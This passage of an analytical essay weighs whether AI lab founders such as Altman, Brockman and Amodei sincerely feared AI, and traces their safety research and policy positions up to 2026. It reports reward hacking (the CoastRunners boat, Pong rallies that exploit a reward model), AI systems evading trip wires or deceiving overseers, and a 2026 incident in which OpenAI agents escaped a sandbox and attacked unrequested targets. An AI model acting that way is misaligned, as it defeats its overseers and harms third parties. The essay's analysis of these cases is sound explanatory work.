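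### Fear of AI as an advantage

Readers can rarely sort these emails into honest ones and ambitious ones. In a single message on 31 January 2018, Brockman expressed a fear of extinction and listed that fear among OpenAI's competitive strengths. Musk had just told him that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google, and Brockman was trying to win Musk back.

"Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. To keep it, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, give governments unbiased advice and put more effort into safety than "the fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. The phrase may refer to DeepMind's ethics board, though he did not name an institution. He also wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

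Brockman probably believed some of that last part, since he was promising to lose the race in some circumstances in an email meant to persuade a very competitive man that OpenAI could win. But Musk had been saying for years that AI might kill everyone, so he was also the person most likely to be impressed by such a promise. Elsewhere in the email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. A founder who believed that could take the risk of extinction seriously and still feel comfortable building AGI as fast as possible.

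Altman made his clearest private statement about money that August, when he sent Musk the terms for investors in the planned profit-making arm. According to Field, Altman wrote that he did not expect to take any equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if it turned out they were going to build something valuable but not AGI.

Musk was no longer on the board and could offer Altman little except goodwill and perhaps more donations, so Altman had little to gain by saying this. That suggests he really did expect AGI and thought it would matter more than owning shares. The investors' document also warned that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. But a person can expect a technology to change everything without fearing it, and whoever ran the company that built AGI would have enormous power even without owning shares.

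## Dario Amodei's safety research from 2016

Dario Amodei gave fewer public warnings than Altman or Musk, but he spent several years researching AI safety. Research takes months of skilled work, so people are less likely to do it for show than to write an alarming blog post. Amodei's research is good evidence that he feared a catastrophe only if it concerned catastrophe and he gave something up to do it. Both conditions are open to doubt, because his best-known paper uses a cleaning robot as its main example, and a method he helped to develop later made chatbots much more useful to paying customers.

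### From physics to AI

Amodei earned a doctorate in physics at Princeton University, where he built models of the brain because he wanted to understand intelligence. By the time he finished, AI had begun to work well, and he decided he would learn more by building it, according to Wiblin's (2017) *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. At Baidu he helped lead the team behind Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. He then worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and joined OpenAI in July 2016.

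By November 2017, Amodei was leading OpenAI's safety research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). He later became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

Amodei was discussing dangerous AI before he worked in the field. In August 2016 he said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that he had been in AI for a couple of years (transcript in Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). He therefore had no AI career to promote when he joined Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn in May 2011. He was sceptical on that call, so it is evidence that he took the subject seriously enough to argue about it, but only weak evidence that he was afraid.

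Amodei worked at Baidu, where worrying about superintelligence was unlikely to win favour because the chief scientist, Andrew Ng, was sceptical of such concerns. During 2015 Amodei nevertheless helped Altman with his blog posts and advised GiveWell on the risks of advanced AI.

Amodei and GiveWell's other scientific adviser, Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, suggested research that might reduce those risks. GiveWell listed two of their ideas. One was to have programs learn people's values and goals, so programmers would not have to write them out by hand. The other was to improve calibration, or how closely a program's confidence matches how often it is right. Amodei published work on both subjects within two years, and GiveWell's list is good evidence that he already connected them with catastrophic risk.

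### A cleaning robot and five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out an agenda for research on accidents. It came out in June, while Amodei was at Google. Chris Olah, who contributed equally, also worked there and later co-founded Anthropic. The other four authors were Steinhardt, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google.

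They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns or make some other technical mistake. The definition leaves out deliberate misuse. To show how accidents happen, they imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five problems its designers would face:

- Side effects arise when the objective covers one task and ignores everything else. A robot that earns points only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way.
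- Reward hacking arises when there is an easier way to score well than doing the job. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight is a problem when people can judge the work but don't have time to check all of it. The robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones without asking about every object.
- Safe exploration is difficult because a program that learns by trial and error must try things it does not yet understand. A robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
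- Distributional shift arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. Chemicals that work well on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office.

Much of the paper is about why simple solutions fail. To prevent side effects, a designer might deduct points for any change to the room since the robot started. But people move things around, so the robot would have a reason to stop them. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy.

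Another option is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. But a robot with a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes can only press it or not. That choice carries just one bit of information, so by this measure the robot has hardly any influence.

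Reward hacking is hard to prevent because designers usually have to reward something they can measure instead of what they want. Suppose a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn the same reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

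Amodei and colleagues wrote little about superintelligence. They cited Bostrom's book and said that nobody needed to "invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, and that it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems with current methods. In their conclusion, they called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and said the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. But they thought it "worthwhile and prudent" to develop an approach to safety that would still be relevant as AI systems became more powerful.

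### Ordinary accidents or a larger fear

The paper can be read as showing concern only about ordinary accidents. It never mentions extinction. Olah (2016), announcing it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today", though important for future systems. Google had a business reason to study them whether or not anyone there feared a catastrophe. MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt to find "a middle way" in the argument about dangerous AI.

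Amodei's own account of his interest in safety also began with ordinary failures. On Conn's podcast, he recalled speech recognition systems that did very well with American accents and terribly with others, and Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. This account can't be complete, because he had discussed the end of humanity with Tallinn five years earlier.

A few passages in the paper also discuss risks well beyond those of cleaning robots. If an AI system's reward depends on a person, the system might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Researchers could leave a tempting flaw in a system as a "trip wire", much like the tripwires Tallinn had suggested on the 2011 call, but a capable enough system might notice the trap and do something less obvious. Amodei and his co-authors thanked Legg, Karnofsky, Sutskever and Brockman for their comments, and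 a Future of Life Institute grant helped pay for Christiano's work.

The other reading is that Amodei expressed a larger fear in terms machine learning researchers would accept, and he more or less confirmed this. Two months after the paper came out, he said in the same podcast that an extremely powerful AI with these problems was "how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He called his disagreement with people who worked on long-term risk "more tactical". He was glad somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted to work on problems he could test.

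He explained the tactics more fully to Wiblin in July 2017. He thought most machine learning researchers believed AI safety was about malevolent machines attacking their creators, or worried that discussing it would encourage that idea. He said researchers could do work that pointed towards AGI without "every other word we say being AGI". They would find a problem that existed in both weak and powerful systems, study it in the weak ones, and update their methods as AI improved. Distributional shift, for example, could cause a system to label a photo offensively now, and could do much worse damage later if someone trained an AGI in a simulation and then released it into the real world.

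The tactics worked. According to Amodei, Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions". In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, transcribed by Coconote, one of them recalled that it seemed like the first mainstream paper on AI safety.

But the same success makes the paper weak evidence of what its authors feared. Like the 2015 open letter, it appealed to people who did not fear a catastrophe, and such people could have written most of it. The evidence that Amodei feared one comes mainly from what he said about the research.

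Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome that people should still take seriously, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as it got closer. He rejected the view he attributed to some people at MIRI, that disaster was the likely or default outcome.

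Amodei was just as worried that someone, such as a disturbed person or a hostile government, would misuse an AGI that worked as intended. He used to argue that it would be good to build AGI soon, while the world was fairly peaceful. By 2017 he was no longer sure the world was peaceful enough.

Amodei gave both interviews to organisations that were already concerned about AI risk, and OpenAI wanted recruits and donations from people who shared that concern. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) had announced that it was recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Amodei's presence probably made OpenAI more attractive to such a donor, so he had some reason to sound worried.

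However, Amodei told these audiences that there was a substantial chance the gloomiest analyses misunderstood the problem, and that he was "pretty suspicious" of safety research that nobody could test by experiment. MIRI did a lot of mathematical work of that kind. Someone pretending to be afraid to please donors or recruits would probably have agreed with these audiences more. So Amodei's fear was probably sincere, but it was milder than Altman's blog posts might suggest.

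### The boat race

Amodei continued this research at OpenAI. In December 2016, he and Jack Clark, who would also co-found Anthropic, described a case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a program that scored well would also finish the race.

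The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the program never needed to finish the race and scored 20% more on average than human players.

Amodei later told Wiblin that a small change in how a program earns points can greatly change what it does, and that people can't easily foresee this from the scoring rules. The boat was a real example of the first step in the basic argument for AI risk, that people are bad at writing down what they want. It gave no evidence for the later steps, in which a system gathers resources and resists anyone who tries to correct it. The researchers could see what had gone wrong by watching the game, and nobody was hurt.

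A later mathematical result suggests the problem is very general. Suppose finishing the race earns 100 points and circling earns 120. A program that circles half the time earns an average of 110 points but finishes only half its races. The more often it circles, the more points it earns and the fewer races it finishes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that if a program can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, and two measures of success rank those behaviours differently, then some change in behaviour will raise one score and lower the other, unless one measure gives every behaviour the same score. Designers can sometimes avoid this conflict by limiting the program to a fixed list of behaviours, but a general-purpose AI is useful partly because it has no such list.

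### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested that idea six months later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Amodei and Shane Legg were co-authors.

OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the paper, partly because Amodei thought the labs were less likely to come into conflict if their researchers knew one another.

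The method has three steps, which repeat throughout training:

1. A program tries a task, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which clips people prefer.
3. The first program practises whatever the reward model scores highly, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

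The reward model gives each clip a score and turns the two scores into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 2, the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip A is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to about 71%. When a person's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts the reward model's scores.

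The number of comparisons people had to make depended on the task.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 for each task | Usually close to training with the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each game | Good in some games, poor in others |
| Making a simulated robot do backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Making a simulated robot run on one leg | 800 | Success in under an hour of human time |
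| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Success for much of the game |

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, which took between half an hour and five hours for the robot tasks and Atari games. The researchers estimated that training a program on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. People could easily recognise a good backflip, although nobody had written a scoring rule for one and it isn't obvious how anyone would.

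The results were less reliable than the backflips suggest. The researchers ran each robot task and game with real human feedback only once, and in the game Q\*bert the program failed to get past the first level. When they collected all the feedback at the start, reward hacking came back. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, repeating the same rally forever. People had to keep correcting the reward model as the program found new ways to exploit it.

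This would be a serious weakness in a system more capable than the people watching it, who might prefer an answer because it looked right or fail to notice that the system was deceiving them. Amodei told Wiblin that the method was only a little progress on one safety problem, and that people would not want AI systems tricking them.

None of the five problems in the 2016 paper had a complete solution by 2026. Language models have made some of them easier, because a model can learn from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. To get a high score, though, it may still do something people don't want. Oversight has become harder in one respect, since AI systems now do long and complicated work that people struggle to check.

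### When safety research makes a better product

Amodei told Wiblin that most goals in real life, such as holding a conversation or being a good personal assistant, are too complicated to write as a scoring rule. He had done the research partly because he feared AGI. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, one of the most successful products in the industry. People compared written answers instead of video clips, and their preferences helped turn a program that continued text into one that answered questions and followed instructions.

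From the start, Amodei saw that safety and usefulness could go together. In Conn's podcast, he said that nobody would sell a cleaning robot that asked its owner about every object, because constant questions might "destroy the economic value of the system". Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a step towards both "practical applications" and powerful AI that served complex human values. Because the work had practical uses, a researcher who did not fear catastrophe could also have wanted to do it.

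ChatGPT's profits can hardly have been Amodei's motive, since ChatGPT was more than five years away. He told Wiblin, "I've no interest in getting rich from AGI", because AGI would change what money meant. This was easy to say while OpenAI had no equity to offer him, and he later owned part of Anthropic.

He did not give up much to do this research either. He told people thinking of following him that safety researchers needed the same skills as other machine learning researchers and could expect secure, well-paid careers. If his work turned out to have nothing to do with AGI, it would still be machine learning research, and he said he would be "pretty happy in that world". His choice to study safety is therefore weaker evidence that he was sincerely worried about AI risk than it would have been in a field with few jobs.

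Amodei took some professional risk by working on safety, since he could have joined a more crowded area of research where nobody would have questioned the purpose of his work. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 people, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Most of their colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Some thought the team's papers were ordinary machine learning.

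This kind of safety research may not reduce the danger. If it makes AI easier to control, it also makes AI easier to sell, and the profits can pay for more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up, though probably only a little. ChatGPT's success suggests that he underestimated this effect.

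Amodei could reply that researchers cannot learn to control advanced AI without having it to study. OpenAI generally held in 2017 that people who wanted to work on safety had to be at the forefront of AI. Sozai's *Building Anthropic*, a summary of the founders' later conversation, likewise describes safety research and building larger language models as deeply interconnected. Someone could honestly believe this whether they feared AGI or mainly wanted to build it. Amodei was acting on that belief by the time he was helping to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3.

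## Whether the concern lasted once the companies had money at stake

A founder's early fear of AI can explain what he asked governments for in 2023 only if he still felt it then. The founders have said and done a great deal since they acquired a commercial stake, and the most useful evidence comes from times when caution would have hurt their companies.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, five months before it legally formed its for-profit arm. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that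 the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's charter promised in April 2018 that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. Brockman had expressed much the same concern to Musk in private three months earlier, when he wrote that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. Keeping the promise would have been very expensive, since a company that stops competing gives up its future products and probably much of its staff. But OpenAI kept for itself the decision about whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it has never stopped competing to help one.

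The charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race, saying that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because arguing for good policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI has kept to that reasoning longer than to its promise to step aside. On 26 April 2026 Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments in *Our principles*, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the promise was missing. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Everybody would then pause together, whereas the old promise might have required OpenAI to lose the race.

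An honest reason for the change is that the charter described one careful project pulling ahead, but by 2026 several companies were close together. If OpenAI had stood aside for one of them, the others would have kept going. OpenAI also had far more to lose. Nobody owned shares in it when it published the charter, but by April 2026 it was worth about $800 billion, according to Desmarais.

### GPT-2 and the profit-making arm

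In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write convincing paragraphs on many subjects, but decided not to release it. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Dario Amodei, Sutskever and their co-authors explained that they feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam.

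None of these is a catastrophic AI risk, so the decision is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI still feared extinction. But OpenAI called the decision an experiment. In its charter, it had said it expected safety concerns to make it publish less, and it thought this might be an early case of those concerns. It was practising on a weak system, which is how Amodei had said in 2017 that safety research should work.

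OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size, then one about a quarter of the size, according to MIT Technology Review. By November, other people had reproduced the work. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and released the full model, The Verge (2019) reported.

Holding GPT-2 back cost OpenAI little money, because it had nothing to sell yet. The post announcing the decision also attracted attention and invited readers to apply for jobs. OpenAI announced its profit-making arm 25 days later, though there is no evidence that it planned the GPT-2 post to publicise the new arm.

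In his 2026 principles, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said OpenAI had learned from it to release stronger models step by step, so that society could adjust to each one. This may be an honest lesson from experience, but it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company sells the models it releases. Even if one model is harmless, the next may not be, and in 2015 Altman had feared a machine that improved too quickly for anyone to correct it.

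OpenAI's profit-making arm had its own safeguard, a limit on what investors could earn. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, could earn at most $20 billion. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman explained that without a limit the company might have a reason to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

As an invented example, suppose a cautious plan would certainly earn Microsoft $15 billion, and a reckless plan had an even chance of earning it $100 billion or nothing. Without a limit on Microsoft's earnings, the reckless plan is much better because it would earn $50 billion on average. With a $20 billion limit, it would earn only $10 billion on average, so Microsoft would prefer the cautious plan. But if the cautious plan earned only $5 billion, Microsoft would choose the reckless one even with the limit.

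Altman named three protections in that post: the promise to step aside, the limit on returns, and a non-profit with power over the whole company. OpenAI adopted them because it expected competition to tempt it, but it gave up two as competition grew. It dropped the limit on returns in 2025, when its for-profit arm changed its legal form, and its 2026 principles don't include the promise to step aside. The non-profit still exists as a foundation.

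### What became of Altman's proposals

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, and he recommended safety standards and independent audits. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. He said his worst fear was that the industry would do the world significant harm only after another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named it.

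Altman was much clearer in writing six days later. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world had to prepare for "the possibility of existential risk". They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year. Both ideas went further than anything Altman had proposed in 2015, although his company was now selling one of the most successful products in the industry.

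On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman and other witnesses how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, and a licence for only the most capable models need not be heavy-handed. Still, Altman sounded very different from 2023, when he had asked for a form of advance approval himself, and from 2015, when he had thought a little regulation would not cancel out America's lead.

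The next month Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In 2015 he had warned that progress might suddenly go vertical. Now he wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ten years earlier he had wanted a person to approve every round of that process. He still wanted to solve alignment, or getting AI systems to act on what people really want, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he no longer asked governments to deal with the danger.

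The warnings came back in 2026. In July an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and broke into another company's system. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Altman called the escape the company's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that people could control it.

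That September Altman also backed Amodei's call to slow AI development and accepted that this would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) listed the outcomes he most wanted to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and one person, company or country using it to gain enormous power. He had written about the first on his blog in 2015 and about the second in his emails to Musk.

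On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

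They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one test in 2019, when the previous record was 99 and people scored between 1 and 2. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

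| Proposal in 2015 | May 2023 | May and June 2025 | September to November 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new government agency | A US licensing agency and international inspectors | Advance approval would be "disastrous" | Countries should share standards (September); no role for government (November) | Weakened |
| Observe progress and see what systems can do | Inspections, audits and tracking of computing power | Not in his essay | Companies share a measure of capability | Returned without inspectors |
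| Safeguards beyond a certain point in development | Safety standards and limits on release | Solve alignment, with no rule requiring it | Proof of safeguards before each threshold | Returned |
| The first SMI must have no effect on the world | Absent | Give superintelligence to everyone | AI should give people more power | Dropped |
| Public money for safety research | OpenAI and others do the research | Not in his essay | OpenAI's foundation helps to pay for work on AI risks | Weakened |
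| A plan for living alongside SMI | The public decides the limits democratically | People and machines merge slowly | Limits rise as people become more capable | Survived in another form |

Altman kept saying that AI might escape human control, though sometimes quietly. His views on what governments should do changed much more. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards, but, as Faisal pointed out, he did not mention government involvement in his post of 30 November.

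### Amodei's change of mind about slowing down

By the time Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, he and Altman disagreed about how seriously to take the danger. His departure over safety is weak evidence that he believed in the danger, because it was not a sacrifice. He left to run his own company, in which he held equity from the start, and an ambitious researcher with no fear of AI might have done the same.

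Amodei (2026) gave his own explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He thought the size of the risk depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could reduce it for everyone. Other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who cared about those methods. He called this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

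In the essay, Amodei dated his work on AI risk to 2016, although he was arguing with Tallinn about it in 2011 and advising GiveWell in 2015. He may have been counting only published research, but if he had been trying to exploit his early record, he would probably not have left out the first five years.

Amodei's view of the danger has changed less than his view of what to do about it. In 2017 he told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he criticised people who in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In September 2026 he wrote that companies had to slow down.

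In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for concern: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that escaped at OpenAI had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. In his view, studying the models of that time to learn how to control powerful ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This seems to conflict with his 2017 advice to study safety problems in weak systems first, though he could answer that such research was worth doing but did not justify delaying AI.

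In the November essay, he asked Congress for a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models and let others test and audit them. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and rules for the pace of the most advanced AI.

Anthropic made some changes without waiting for a law. It delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier,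 it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up a large part of a company's lead. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that no security incident had forced the delay and that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a chief executive has strong reason to promise growth.

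Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. The announcement did not make Amodei poorer, though he could not have counted on the shares rising.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote that the 14-day wait was hopelessly small. He compared it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He imagined six more generations of Anthropic's models after AI starts improving itself in earnest, over which the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days each time, which would add up to 12 to 18 months.

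### Hassabis and Legg

At DeepMind, by contrast, Hassabis sounded calmest in 2015 and 2016, soon after he sold the company, and more concerned later. He signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and in August 2026 he stopped running DeepMind day to day because he felt AGI was close.

Commercial pressure can't easily explain why he became more worried, because Google was selling AI products by 2023 and had more to lose from public fear than in 2015. The simplest explanation is that he had always thought AGI would be dangerous if people were careless, and that it now seemed much nearer.

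Legg has changed less. He has become more hopeful that researchers can solve the problem, but he signed the 2023 statement and has never withdrawn his 2011 warning.

He also warned of an arms race between large companies, and that part of the warning is harder to reconcile with his conduct, because he has since spent more than a decade at one of the companies in the race. Constantin reported that, the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI improving AI, Google DeepMind attributed the recent gains of its Gemini models to such self-improvement.

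### Why their positions changed

New evidence is a good explanation for why Altman and Amodei changed their tone in 2026. Agents had broken out of a test by then, and neither man could have pointed to such an event in 2023. New evidence explains Altman's calm in 2025 less well. He might have been reassured that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day without a catastrophe, but he had argued in 2015 that slow progress could suddenly speed up, which would make a few quiet years weak evidence of safety.

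Politics fits the dates better than money does. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when senators of both parties seemed to want them. He rejected advance approval in 2025, when Donald Trump was president and Cruz chaired the committee. When Altman and Amodei published their posts on 30 November 2026, calls for new restrictions were growing, and Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Altman may have believed much the same thing throughout and asked for what he thought he could get, or he may have said what his audience wanted to hear.

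Politics did not change Amodei's position in the same way. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted military use of its models, according to Desmarais. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI signed a military agreement soon afterwards.

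Anthropic's refusal was expensive, although it led some users to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. The refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic feared losing control of AI, because the dispute was about how people would use AI that worked as intended. But Amodei had told GiveWell in 2015 that military uses might be among the most serious risks, so he was acting on a concern he had before he had a company.

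A founder may also keep his belief while competition changes his behaviour. For example, Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 on its own. He called the 14-day wait an experiment that might be extended. Still, the difference is a rough measure of how much longer he thinks Anthropic could wait if its rivals were equally careful. OpenAI made the same point when it said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind.

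In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead, so the request would look the same whether it came from fear or greed. Karpf concluded that, whatever Amodei's motives, the industry should not be left to police itself.

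### Fear as a reason to build first

Critics argue that fear of AI became the founders' reason for building it and so brought the danger closer, which is a more serious charge than hypocrisy. Legg and Hassabis started DeepMind partly because they believed careful people should build AI first. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic after losing confidence in OpenAI, and each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

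Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence so that it could also lead a race on safety, and that other companies would follow it in both. He believes Anthropic's safety standard is still too low, which would make this a bad trade-off. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over others but also speeds up the field. He added in a footnote that a company can exert some of this influence without being in the lead.

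The founders argue that somebody would have built AI anyway. Altman wrote this to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Amodei made a similar argument in November 2026, adding that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

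The founders are probably right that AI would have arrived without any one of them. Google was already spending heavily on it in 2015, and computers were getting cheaper for everyone. But the critics are mostly concerned with how soon it arrives. Suppose founding a company brings dangerous AI forward by three years, and the company's safety research is worth one extra year of preparation. The world then has two fewer years to prepare, even though somebody would eventually have built the same machine. Nobody knows the real figures, and if they were reversed, the founders would be right.

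The reply that one founder's leaving would not stop the race has also become truer because the founders acted on it. In 2010 only a handful of companies were trying to build AGI, and a few determined people might have had some influence over all of them. Once DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, no single founder could stop the race by leaving it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implied that Altman was in a position to do something about it. Altman could slow OpenAI, as he has done briefly, but by 2026 he could no longer slow AI alone.

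This objection is stronger if the founders were sincere, because people who thought AI might kill everyone had more reason to ask whether another laboratory would help.

### The founders' motives in 2023

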